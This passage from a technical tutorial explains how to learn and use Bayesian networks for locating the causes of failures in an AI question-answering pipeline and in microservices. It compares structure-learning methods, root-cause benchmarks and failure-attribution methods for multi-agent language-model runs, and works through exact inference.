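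An early wrong test result can cause further mistakes, because removing a connection changes which sets PC tries later. In the original algorithm, the result can also depend on the order of the columns. PC-Stable avoids this dependence on column order by updating the connections only after it has finished all the tests of one size. *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures* (Scutari, 2018) found that algorithms based on independence tests were often less accurate than score-based ones and seldom faster. Hybrids, which use tests to narrow down a score-based search, were no more accurate than algorithms that use tests alone.

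PC assumes that the log includes every common cause. If the hospital's team had not recorded S, then R, M and K would remain connected to each other, since no recorded variable explains why they fail together. D is independent of M and of K, so PC would orient the edges as M → R and K → R. An engineer might then try to improve retrieval by fixing the router, which would have no effect.

Fast causal inference (FCI) allows for hidden common causes. In this example, it would mark the M–R connection as "R does not cause M", leaving open whether M causes R or a hidden variable affects both. The engineers know that the search step does not depend on the router, so they would conclude that there is a hidden common cause and look for it. However, Kitson and colleagues describe simulations with hidden variables in which FCI and similar algorithms produced graphs no more accurate than those from algorithms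 that do not allow for such variables.

### Continuous optimisation and NOTEARS

Some logs record continuous measurements, such as response times and similarity scores. NOTEARS, a method from 2018, turns the search for a graph of such variables into a single numerical optimisation. It represents the graph as a matrix W whose entries give the strength of each possible arrow, with zero meaning no arrow. The method minimises the squared error in predicting each variable from its parents, plus a penalty for the total strength of the arrows. To rule out cycles, it requires that

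h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − n = 0

Here W∘W is the matrix with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and n is the number of variables. Any path that leads back to its starting point makes h positive. If two variables are joined by arrows of strength a in one direction and b in the other, h = 2 cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Because h changes smoothly with the strengths, standard optimisation software can solve the problem.

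NOTEARS did well in its original tests on simulated data, but Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) questioned those results in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*. In typical simulations, each variable adds its own noise to the noise it receives from its parents, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. A simple baseline that sorted the variables by variance and then chose parents by regression performed as well as NOTEARS. On data rescaled to give every variable the same variance, NOTEARS no longer found the true graph or its equivalence class.

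Changing a variable's units can reverse the direction the method chooses. Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1. The total squared error is 2 for A → B and 2.5 for B → A, so the method correctly chooses A → B. If we record A in units ten times smaller, the errors become 101 and 52, and the method chooses B → A. *Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) showed that one can control the resulting graph by changing the variables' variances.

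Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) dispute that variance order is the full explanation in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*. They constructed a case in which variance always rises along the arrows and NOTEARS still returns the wrong graph. They argue that its squared-error score is reliable only when the variables have similar amounts of noise, and rescaling can make those amounts unequal. They also tested GOLEM-NV, a related method that allows unequal noise, on 50-variable graphs with a million samples. GOLEM-NV made about 120 errors, compared with 50 for a graph with no arrows, 1.6 for PC and 0.6 for a fast version of GES.

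Both explanations are reasons against using NOTEARS on a log of zeros and ones. A variable that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so rarer failures have lower variance. In the log of 1,000 runs, the variance is 0.090 for S and 0.029 for M, so squared error alone would favour the wrong direction, M → S.

### How far to trust each arrow

When many graphs have similar scores, reporting only the best one overstates how certain it is. In the 50-run log, adding S → M changes BIC by 1.10 − 1.96 = −0.86. BIC approximates the logarithm of the probability of the data given the graph, so the data are about e^(−0.86) = 0.42 times as probable under the graph with the arrow as under the graph without it. If both graphs were equally likely beforehand and time order rules out M → S, the arrow has a probability of 0.42/1.42, or about 30%, and simply dropping it would lose that information.

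For larger graphs, sampling can estimate these probabilities. A common method repeatedly proposes adding or removing one random arrow. It accepts every change that makes the graph more probable. The more a change lowers the graph's probability, the less often the method accepts it. After many steps, the share of sampled graphs that contain an arrow estimates that arrow's probability. The sampler can take a long time to reach all the plausible graphs, so the team should check that runs from different starting points agree.

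The bootstrap is simpler and works with any algorithm. The team draws a new log of the same size by picking rows at random, with repeats allowed, and learns the graph again. The team repeats this a few hundred times and counts how often each arrow appears. In the 50-run log, the evidence for S → M depends on one failed run, which will be missing from 36% of the new logs. If several runs come from the same incident, the team should resample whole incidents instead of rows.

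A high bootstrap frequency only means the result does not depend on a few rows. If the log omits S, the false arrow M → R could appear in nearly every resampled log, because the association between routing and retrieval failures is real.

### Building in what the team knows

The most useful knowledge about an AI system is usually the order of its steps. The hospital's variables form four layers: D and S, then R and M, then G and K, then Y. If arrows can only point from an earlier layer to a later one, the number of possible graphs falls from 1.1 billion to 262,144.

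The layers also make the search easy. No choice of parents can create a cycle, so we can choose the best parents for each variable separately. D and S each have one possible set of parents, R and M each have 4, G and K each have 16, and Y has 64. We only need to score these 106 sets to find the best graph.

Banning an arrow can hide a mistake. The layers rule out any connection between D and S, but the independence of D and S is the graph's most doubtful assumption, so the team should test it separately.

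A team can also require arrows it is sure about. Kitson and colleagues report that, in one comparison, required arrows improved learned graphs more than any other kind of knowledge, while forbidding individual arrows had little effect. Most possible arrows are absent from the true graph, so a single ban rarely changes anything. With some algorithms, an expert instead answers questions about the arrows whose probability is close to 50%. In tests on networks with 23 to 56 variables, this took 10 to 16 questions with 50 rows of data and about 5 with 1,000 rows, and it reduced errors by about a quarter.

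Researchers can also use language models to propose arrows. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 the names and descriptions of the variables in well-known networks and asked for the whole graph. The table shows how many connections had to be added, removed or redirected to reach the correct equivalence class. The three algorithms learned from 100 rows of data, but o3 was given no rows.

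| Network | PC-Stable | Hill climbing | GES | o3 without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Asia | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Child | 20 | 20 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Insurance | 51 | 54 | 72 | 35.6 |
| Alarm | 46 | 50 | 50 | 41.8 |

The true Cancer and Asia networks have 4 and 8 arrows, so on these two the algorithms did no better than a graph with no arrows. These networks may have been in the language model's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the gains came from reasoning, not memory. But a model's training data contains more about the causes of lung disease than about the faults of a newly built AI system. Adding rows of data did not always help. When a second model revised the Insurance graph using scores from 100 rows, the result had 40.2 errors, more than o3 made without data.

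A safer approach is to treat proposed arrows as a prior that the log can overrule. In *KG-SoftMAP*, Xu and Corter (2026) add a term to the BDeu score for each arrow in the graph. The term is the logarithm of the arrow's prior odds, and it rises in a straight line with the confidence w that an expert or language model has given the arrow:

ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = β₀ + β₁ · w

Here θ is the prior probability of the arrow. Suppose we assign a prior probability of 5% to arrows that nobody proposed (w = 0) and 95% to arrows proposed with full confidence (w = 1). Then β₀ = −2.94 and β₁ = 5.89, and an arrow with a confidence of 0.8 gets a bonus of 1.77. In the 50-run log, this bonus would raise the BIC change for S → M from −0.86 to +0.91, so we would keep the arrow. In the 1,000-run log, the BIC change is already +29.5 without the bonus, so the prior hardly matters.

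Xu and Corter tested the method on simulated data from known networks after hiding most of the values. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 if every arrow and its direction are correct. The method scored 0.19 to 0.32 with only 5% of the values visible, and 0.44 to 0.97 with 20% or more. Methods that used only the data scored near zero. But the new method also scored zero when the proposed graph contained no useful information, so most of its success came from that graph. Arrows proposed by a language model helped a great deal, even though only 54–62% of them were correct on two of the three networks. These scores may not apply to failure logs, because those usually have few failures rather than many missing values.

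*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) uses a language model to generate artificial rows of data instead of proposing arrows for the graph. A standard Bayesian algorithm learns from these rows, and the result acts as a prior for learning from the real data. On four published networks, artificial data from a small Llama model gave better results than treating all graphs as equally likely. This approach could help distinguish between graphs when the log is too short to do so, but a team should not count the artificial rows as real runs.

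### Where the assumptions fail

*Introduction to Graphical Modelling* (2010) warns that hidden parents can lead to false arrows, as in the example without S. Most algorithms also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. This assumption fails if two effects cancel out. Suppose unusual questions make retrieval worse, but the router sends them to a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes. Wrong drafts could then be equally common for familiar and unusual questions, and PC would find no connection between S and G even though S affects the draft in two ways.

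Near-deterministic gates cause a similar problem. Y is an AND gate, so if the checker missed every error, Y would always equal G. R would then add no information about G once we knew Y, or about Y once we knew G. PC would therefore remove both R–G and R–Y, and the graph would show no link between retrieval and wrong answers.

The same thing can happen in practice if the checker misses 98% of errors. A log of 1,000 runs would contain about 95 wrong drafts, and the checker would catch only about two of them, so the tests would depend almost entirely on those two runs. When the design already fixes a gate's output, the team should write the output's table by hand and exclude the output from the search for the other arrows.

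Structure learning also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the log. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption by adding time to the graph as a variable without parents. If the graph is causal and faithful, time has an arrow into another variable if and only if the system has changed. The hospital's team could use the version number in the same way. An arrow from the version to G alone would suggest that drafting had changed and the other components had not.

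### Choosing a method

How much to rely on the log should depend on the number of failures it records, and how to search for the graph on the number of variables. The limits below are rough, because a strong cause can show up after five failures, while a weak one may take hundreds to detect.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about ten failures of a component | Keep its arrows from the data flow, and use the log to estimate probabilities and to question doubtful arrows |
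| More failures, known layers and up to about 20 variables | Score every allowed set of parents with BIC |
| Up to about 100 variables | Use tabu search, or an exact method with a limit on the number of parents |
| Hundreds of variables or more | Use a fast version of GES |
| A possible common cause missing from the log | Run FCI as well, and look for the missing variable |
| Directions that time order cannot settle | Inject a fault into one of the two components, and use GIES or leave out the terms that the tester set |

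With seven variables, four layers and about 30 routing failures per 1,000 runs, the hospital's team can score all 106 sets of parents and use the bootstrap to check the result. If an arrow from the data flow is missing from the learned graph, the team should keep it until the log contains enough failures to show that it has little effect. If the learned graph contains an arrow that the data flow rules out, the team should look for a missing common cause or labeling errors before adding it.

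## How well learned graphs locate the causes of real failures

A learned graph helps with repairs only if it leads engineers to the component where a failure began. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on cloud applications built from microservices, small programs that call one another to handle a request. One slow service can delay many others, so the symptoms often appear far from the cause. The researchers inject the faults themselves, so they know where each failure began.

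### How accurate the graphs are

Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine graph-learning methods, including PC, FCI, GES and a variant of NOTEARS, on simulated data from known graphs. They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of learned arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of true arrows that the method found. Suppose a method learns ten connections for the hospital system, and six of them are among the eight true ones. Ignoring directions, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. If two of the six point the wrong way, counting directions lowers F1 to 0.44.

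The table shows the best score that any of the nine methods reached with default settings. Errors are missing, extra and reversed arrows.

| Simulated data | Variables | True arrows | Best F1 | Best F1 ignoring direction | Fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous values | 10 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 16 |
| Continuous values | 50 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 104 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 5 | 10 | 13–19 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 14 |
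| Whole numbers from 0 to 5 | 50 | 85–104 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 86 |
| Imitated service measurements | 10 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 13 |
| Imitated service measurements | 50 | 125 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 144 |

On two of the three 50-variable datasets, every method made more errors than a graph with no arrows, which makes one error for each true arrow. On the third, the best method made about as many errors as the empty graph.

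More data helped in some cases. On one of the 10-variable datasets, FCI's F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.5 when the number of measurements grew from 125 to 4,000. On the simulated service measurements with 50 variables, extra data made little difference. Tuning the methods' settings improved most of the small graphs but lowered PC's F1 on the 50-variable continuous data from 0.38 to 0.31.

A team that knows the order of its system's steps can set most of the graph's edge directions without learning them from data. Scores that ignore direction are therefore more useful to that team, and they are fairly good on small systems.

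### From a graph to a suspect

Many methods rank the variables in a learned graph to find the cause of a failure, because the graph alone does not identify it. Some use PageRank, which gives a high score to variables that many other high-scoring variables point to. Others take a random walk through the graph and count how often it visits each variable.

Pham and colleagues tested 21 root-cause methods on three demonstration applications, Online Boutique (12 services), Sock Shop (15) and Train Ticket (64). They overloaded a processor or disk, leaked memory, or delayed or dropped network traffic, each time in one of five services. Their main score, Avg@5, takes the share of failures in which a method ranked the faulty service in its top k, and averages that share over k = 1 to 5. A method that always ranked the faulty service second would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. Random guessing among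 12 services would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/(5 × 12) = 0.25 on average.

The table below shows the reported scores averaged over the five types of fault. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the method a failure start time that was one minute too late.

| Method | Graph | Online Boutique | Train Ticket | Train Ticket, start time a minute late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 0.25 | 0.07 | – |
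| PC with PageRank | Learned | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| RCD | Learned in small pieces | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| CausalRCA | Learned | 0.82 | 0.25 | – |
| CIRCA | Learned with PC | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| NSigma | None | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| BARO | None | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The usual combination of a standard learning algorithm with PageRank or a random walk was hardly better than guessing. This had gone unnoticed because earlier studies did not include a random baseline.

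Errors in the graph explain part of this. The ranking step makes them worse because it scores a service mainly by its position in the graph, and a service can be central without having changed. CIRCA also used a graph learned with PC, but it tested whether each measurement had changed in a way that its parents did not explain, and it did far better. The graph may have contributed little to that success, because NSigma, which only measures how far each service departs from its own normal behaviour, scored higher than CIRCA on both systems.

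BARO (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) uses no graph either. It estimates when the failure began, then compares each measurement before and after that time. It divides the change by the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), whereas NSigma uses the standard deviation.

This difference explains the last column. Suppose a service normally takes 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, and a fault raises this to 1,000. The change is 90 standard deviations. If the recorded start time is a minute late, a ten-minute sample meant to show normal behaviour contains one minute of the failure. Its mean rises to 190 and its standard deviation to 270, so the change is now only 3 standard deviations. Any other service with a large jump would also score about 3, so the ranking can no longer separate them. BARO's score falls only from about 67 to 58, because a minute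 of extreme values barely changes the percentiles.

BARO did badly on simulated failures in which the fault changed how one variable depended on its parents without causing a surge. On the 10-variable version of this data, which had values from 0 to 5, BARO scored 0.22, below the 0.30 of random choice, while RCD scored 0.89. Pham and colleagues consider such failures unlike those of real cloud services, but these failures may be more typical of AI components. If an update made the hospital's drafting model ignore the returned pages, the main change would be in the relationship between R and G, and no measurement would have to jump.

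### Newer comparisons

Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, repeated the comparison with 735 injected failures of 11 types in the same three applications. The table shows the share of failures in which the service that caused the failure ranked first or in the top three.

| Method | Graph | First | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | None | 68% | 91% |
| CIRCA | Learned with PC | 56% | 87% |
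| BRCD | Learned | 29% | 58% |
| BARO | None | 19% | 74% |
| PC with PageRank | Learned | 9% | 21% |
| Simple traversal | Measured from the running system | 9% | 24% |

Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu presented Bayesian root cause discovery (BRCD) at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In Pham's tests, BRCD ranked the cause first more often than BARO did, but ranked it in the top three less often.

An average over five ranks can hide low accuracy for first place, as it does for BARO. In one disk failure, BARO ranked the service with the disk fault second, behind an unrelated email service whose response time had risen from 4.6 to 5.0 milliseconds. That response time had hardly varied before the failure, so BARO divided the change by a number close to zero, which produced a high score.

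CIE, the new method, distinguishes between a component's internal and external measurements. Internal measurements, such as processor and disk use, describe the component's own state, while external ones, such as response time and error rate, are visible to the services that call it. A service that calls a slow backend ten times per request can show ten times the backend's delay, so the service with the largest delay may not be the cause. But the calling service's own disk and memory measurements should look normal. CIE therefore adds each component's worst internal score to its worst external score. When Pham used the interquartile range throughout, the right service ranked first in 54% of failures with external measurements alone, 15% with internal ones alone, and 65% with both.

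These results still do not rule out learned graphs. Pham chose CIE's default settings using the same 735 failures, which favours CIE. But every method received the exact time of the fault, which favours CIRCA, because it did badly when that time was off by one minute. CIE's central assumption also failed in about a third of the cases, because retries and shared machines can disturb the internal measurements of healthy services. In one set of 30 Sock Shop failures, apparently all caused by faulty code, CIE ranked the right service first in 20% of cases and CIRCA in 37%, although their Avg@5 scores did not differ significantly. Code faults are the closest match here to a wrong draft, because a wrong draft uses no more memory than a right one.

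Some researchers still learn graphs, but smaller ones. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), includes TORAI, a method that needs no map of which service calls which. It groups services by the severity of their symptoms and learns a separate graph for each group. This avoids learning one graph of the whole system, the approach with the worst accuracy.

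### What a known graph adds

Microservices often come with a call graph, a record of which service calls which. Reversing its arrows gives a first causal graph, since a slow service delays the ones that call it. Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, used such a graph for PetShop, a cloud application with three kinds of injected delay. Their method, IDI, accepts a component as the cause if it meets two conditions:

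- The component is abnormal, but none of its parents are.
- Setting the component back to a normal value would have made the final output normal.

IDI ranked the true cause first in 90%, 90% and 100% of cases for the three kinds of delay. A simple search that checks only the parents did so in 80%, 90% and 100% of cases, and RCD, which had to learn its own graph, did so in 7%, 0% and 25%.

The case for known graphs is weaker than this result suggests, because simple traversal in Pham's comparison also had a measured graph and named the right service first in only 9% of cases. Neither paper explains the gap. PetShop contains only delays, which spread along calls, whereas many of the faults in Pham's comparison were overloaded disks and processors. In a system with hundreds of noisy measurements, healthy services may also look abnormal by chance and pass the parent test. The PetShop scores probably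 rest on few cases, because many are multiples of a tenth or a sixth. A correct graph helps, but engineers still need a reliable way to decide which components are abnormal.

The second condition requires a model of how components affect each other, which a plain ranking does not have. In the hospital run from the first section, the data fault and the checker are the only failures without a failed parent. Suppose we set D to 0, keep the recorded states of S, M and K, and use the tables for retrieval and drafting. The probability of a wrong answer is

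0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.709 ≈ 0.044.

Setting K to 0 would reduce it to zero, because the checker would catch the error. Repairing either component would probably have prevented this wrong answer, so the team can choose the cheaper repair. A list of the most abnormal components does not show this.

A counterfactual estimate of what a repair would have changed first works out what unmeasured influences were present in the failed run, then replays them with the repaired component. This requires the model to be accurate at extreme values that are rare or absent in its training data. IDI instead draws the unmeasured influences from normal runs, so it uses the model only where there are plenty of data. When Nagalapatti and colleagues used counterfactual estimates in IDI instead, its score for two of the three kinds of delay fell from 90% to 70%. In a network of binary variables, the corresponding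 weak point is a probability-table row estimated from very few runs.

### When one failure follows another

A graph can also help when an earlier failure in a sequence was not recorded. In 2021, Olivain and colleagues, whose search method for BMW appeared in the last section, tested this on 20,500 simulated patients with 132 possible symptoms. They used a medical example because the conditions to be detected are also rare in medicine. The models had to detect Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless liver condition, without data on whether the patient had jaundice.

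The Bayesian network inferred the probability of jaundice from the symptoms and used it to predict the syndrome. Its F1 score on this sequential task was 0.42, against 0.37 for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds many decision trees. The network did worse than XGBoost at predicting jaundice alone (0.72 against 0.78). Its advantage on the sequential task is small and comes from one simulated dataset.

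The example also shows how a wrong arrow can go unnoticed. The learning method treated jaundice as the earlier failure and a cause of Gilbert's syndrome, but the syndrome is genetic and jaundice is one of its symptoms. Although the arrow was useful for prediction, it would suggest that treating the jaundice could prevent the syndrome.

For a real car fault, Olivain and colleagues started from more than 3,000 measurements and built a network of about 1,800 variables. A second search reduced this to four variables, which engineers then checked. The paper shows that the method can produce a short list of possible causes in a large system, but it gives no accuracy figure for the car, so it doesn't show how often the list is right.

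### Graphs of a single agent run

Research on language-model agents has mostly used a language model to read the record of one failed run and write a graph of what led to what, rather than learning one graph from many runs.

The most common test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One and 126 from algorithm-generated systems. For each run, human experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent responsible for that step.

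Wang, Wu and colleagues (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026) tested a method called CHIEF on these runs. A language model divides the record of a run into subtasks, summarises each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results, and draws arrows between subtasks, agents and steps. It then states what each subtask should have achieved and works backwards to find where the run departed from this. Finally, it traces each error to its origin and drops errors that a later step corrected. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses when the methods were also given the right answer to the task.

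| Method | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One prompt with the whole record | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| FAMAS, which repeats the run many times | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

CHIEF usually found the responsible agent, but in the longer, hand-built runs it missed the exact step in about 70% of cases. FAMAS found the step more often but processed roughly eight times as much text. When CHIEF was not given the correct answer to the task, its accuracy on the generated systems fell to 68.8% for agents and 45.6% for steps.

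It is unclear how much of CHIEF's success comes from the graph. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the graph without the later stages, its accuracy in finding the exact step in hand-built runs rose from 5.2% to 19.0%, but its accuracy in finding the agent fell from 50.0% to 37.9%. They did not test the later stages without the graph.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a later paper, presents a method that traces information backwards from the final failure, marks where errors entered or were corrected, and compares up to four candidate steps. It improved on the previous best accuracy for the exact step by 3.45 percentage points on the 58 hand-built runs, or two more correct answers, and by 4.40 points on the generated runs. Like CHIEF, the method asks a model whether a correction would have saved the run, without applying the correction.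 The replay experiments described earlier provide stronger evidence because they apply the correction and continue the run.

Who&When scores only a single step and agent, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the whole graph in *From Anomalies to Failures*. Their method, CEG-Agent, separates harmless oddities from errors that contributed to the failure, and connects the errors with arrows labelled with relations such as "causes" and "amplifies". To build a test set, they had AI agents draft and criticise graphs for 150 failed runs of web research, customer service and programming. They kept the 100 graphs to which two agents, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no remaining objections. Graphs by eight human experts scored 71.5 out of 100 for agreement with these.

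CEG-Agent's best score was 51.6 on that scale, which gives credit for similar descriptions. It scored 20.5 on a stricter scale, which requires errors to match in location and type. No system tested scored above 2.0 on the stricter scale for "causes" arrows alone. These results may overstate performance, because discarding the runs on which the agents disagreed probably removed many difficult cases, and the model with the best score, Claude Opus 4.7, had also drafted the reference graphs. Stronger models have appeared since, so current systems may do better on both benchmarks.

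Yang and colleagues let agents retry failed tasks with hints from the reference graphs. In customer service, 91.7% of retries succeeded when the hint described the final failure, 80.6% when it listed the errors that caused it, and 77.8% with a general note to try again. In web research, the list of errors worked best, with 17.2% of retries succeeding against 6.9% for the general note, a difference of three tasks out of 29. The less accurate graphs that CEG-Agent produced might also help agents recover, but this experiment did not test them.

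A graph of a single run is not a Bayesian network, even if the two look alike when drawn.

| | Graph of one agent run | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| A node is | An event, such as "the search returned the old guideline" | A variable that has a value in every run, such as R |
| An arrow means | One event led to another in this run | One variable's probabilities depend on another's state |
| A missing arrow means | Nobody identified a link in this run | An assumption of conditional independence |
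| Probabilities | None | A table for every variable |

The graph of the hospital run would show the old guideline leading to a wrong draft. It could not show that drafts are still correct for 29% of familiar questions when retrieval fails, because those runs often end well and nobody graphs them. Counting arrows across many such graphs would not help, since they all describe failures.

However, graphs of single runs can help label the failure log. If a graph shows a bad search result and a wrong draft, the team can check the evidence and then enter R = 1 and G = 1 for that run. The same model should also label a random sample of successful runs, and people should check some of its labels for both failed and successful runs.

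## Computing failure probabilities and working back to causes

With the graph and tables complete, we can use the hospital's network to calculate how often the system will release a wrong answer. We can also work out which component probably failed when a doctor receives one. Both calculations are called inference, and with seven variables we can do them by hand.

### From causes to failures

We can find P(Y=1) directly by listing all 128 possible runs and adding up the probabilities of those that release a wrong answer. Variable elimination gets the same result with less computation by removing one variable at a time. To remove a variable, we multiply the tables that contain it and sum over its values, which leaves a table without it.

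D appears only in its own table and in the table for R, so we start there. Averaging over D gives the probability that retrieval fails for each kind of question:

familiar (S=0): 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.608 = 0.0494

unusual (S=1): 0.95 × 0.314 + 0.05 × 0.7256 = 0.3346

Next we remove R and M. For a familiar question, the draft is wrong with probability

0.9506 × 0.99 × 0.03 + 0.0494 × 0.99 × 0.709 + 0.9506 × 0.01 × 0.515 + 0.0494 × 0.01 × 0.8545 = 0.0682.

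The four terms cover the cases where neither component fails, only retrieval fails, only routing fails, and both fail. The same sum for an unusual question gives 0.3344. Finally, we average over S:

P(G=1) = 0.9 × 0.0682 + 0.1 × 0.3344 = 0.0948

P(Y=1) = 0.9 × 0.0682 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3344 × 0.5 = 0.0290

About one draft in 11 is wrong, and about one answer in 34 is still wrong when it reaches the doctor. We had to keep S in the calculation until the end because it also affects the checker, which misses 20% of errors on familiar questions and 50% on unusual ones.

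### From a failure back to its causes

Now suppose that a doctor reports a wrong answer. The posterior probability of a cause is the probability that the cause and the wrong answer occur together, divided by the probability of the wrong answer. For input shift, the last sum already contains the number we need:

P(S=1 | Y=1) = 0.01672 / 0.02900 = 0.577

For a data fault, we repeat the calculation with D fixed at 1. The draft is then wrong with probability 0.4456 for familiar questions and 0.5723 for unusual ones, so

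P(D=1, Y=1) = 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.4456 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5723 × 0.5) = 0.00544

P(D=1 | Y=1) = 0.00544 / 0.0290 = 0.188.

For retrieval, we need the probability of a wrong draft after a retrieval failure. Averaged over routing, this is 0.71046 for familiar questions and 0.73926 for unusual ones:

P(R=1, Y=1) = 0.9 × 0.0494 × 0.71046 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.33458 × 0.73926 × 0.5 = 0.018684

P(R=1 | Y=1) = 0.018684 / 0.029002 = 0.644

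An engineer then confirms from the log that retrieval failed. The new evidence has probability 0.018684, so we divide by that instead. The probability of input shift rises to 0.012367 / 0.018684 = 0.662, and that of the data fault to 0.005229 / 0.018684 = 0.280.

| Variable | No evidence | Wrong answer released | Retrieval failure also confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault (D) | 0.050 | 0.188 | 0.280 |
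| Input shift (S) | 0.100 | 0.577 | 0.662 |
| Retrieval fails (R) | 0.078 | 0.644 | 1 |
| Routing fails (M) | 0.030 | 0.258 | 0.163 |

Input shift is twice as common as a data fault, but three times as likely to be present when the system releases a wrong answer, because it harms retrieval, routing and the checker at once. A routing failure becomes less likely after the engineer confirms the retrieval failure, since that failure is enough to explain the wrong draft. The probability of input shift would then rise again to 0.819 if the engineer found the document store in order, or fall to 0.256 if the store was stale.

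In the hospital run from the first section, a stale guideline caused the failure and the question was familiar, so this ranking would have put the true cause second. A posterior helps investigators decide where to look first, but it doesn't establish what happened in a particular run.

### The most probable explanation

Instead of asking about each variable separately, we can look for the most probable combination of all the unknown variables. For a released wrong answer, the likeliest combinations are:

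| What failed besides the draft and the checker | Probability |
|---|---|
| Input shift and retrieval | 28.9% |
| Nothing else | 17.2% |
| Data fault and retrieval | 13.2% |
| Input shift and routing | 12.0% |
| Input shift, retrieval and routing | 9.1% |
| Retrieval only | 8.3% |

Here the most likely combination agrees with the separate probabilities, since input shift and retrieval are the only two variables above 50%. But it has a 71% chance of being wrong, so an incident report should also include the next most likely combinations.

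The two methods can also disagree. Suppose the checker catches a wrong draft, so that G = 1 and K = 0. The probability that retrieval failed is then 57%, but in the most probable combination (30%), retrieval worked and the model made the mistake by itself. The 57% is spread over several combinations, including a data fault with failed retrieval (23%), failed retrieval alone (15%) and input shift with failed retrieval (13%). An engineer deciding whether to inspect the search step should use the 57%. The most probable combination is better for reconstructing a whole run, because it considers all the variables together. Choosing the most likely state of each variable separately would give "only retrieval failed", which has a probability of just 15%.

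Variable elimination also finds the best combination if we take the maximum at each step instead of the sum.

### The junction tree and the cost of exact answers

Variable elimination answers one question at a time. A junction tree stores intermediate results, so that the posteriors of all the variables can be calculated together. We build it in three steps:

1. Connect any two parents of the same variable and ignore the direction of the arrows. In the hospital network, this adds the links D–S, R–M and G–K.
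2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. One link, S–G, is enough.
3. Collect the largest groups of variables that are all linked to one another, and join the groups into a tree.

The groups here are {D, S, R}, {S, R, M, G}, {S, G, K} and {G, K, Y}, joined in that order. Neighbouring groups exchange summaries of the variables they share. For example, the first group sums over D and passes a table for S and R to the second. After one pass in each direction, every group has the correct probabilities for its own variables. The four tables have 8 + 16 + 8 + 8 = 40 entries, compared with 128 for the full joint distribution.

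The size of the largest group mostly determines how much computation is needed. Treewidth is the size of that group minus one, when we add links in the way that keeps the group smallest. The hospital network has a treewidth of 3. A hundred two-valued variables with the same treewidth need at most 100 × 2⁴ = 1,600 table entries, but 30 such variables that must all go in one group need more than a billion.

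Bibartiu, Dürr and colleagues (2023), in *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks*, reached this limit on a computer with a terabyte of memory. They modelled cloud services that run as multiple copies on two infrastructures, one with 19 components and one with 440. On both, exact inference worked for up to 27 copies when the copies were independent, but only up to 6 when they had to communicate with each other. The number of connections to model grows in proportion to the number of copies when they are independent, and with its square when they communicate.

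A single large table can account for part of the computation. The table for a gate with 30 parents has about a billion rows, but an OR gate can combine its first two inputs, then combine the result with the third, and so on, which takes only 29 tables of four rows each. Bibartiu and colleagues used such compact gates throughout, so the limits of 27 and 6 came from the way the copies' connections overlapped. Srinivas proposed modeling the system at two levels of detail, which gives each component's internal parts their own branch of the junction tree. The program can skip that branch until an engineer asks for details or has evidence about the parts.

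Exact inference is NP-hard in general, so an algorithm that was fast on all networks would also give a fast method for a large class of problems that have no known one. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves the same for finding the most probable combination of states. If treewidth stays below a fixed limit, the time for exact inference grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag show in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a general algorithm needs small treewidth to be fast, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard logic puzzles are. Results in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) suggest that the memory needed also grows exponentially with treewidth.

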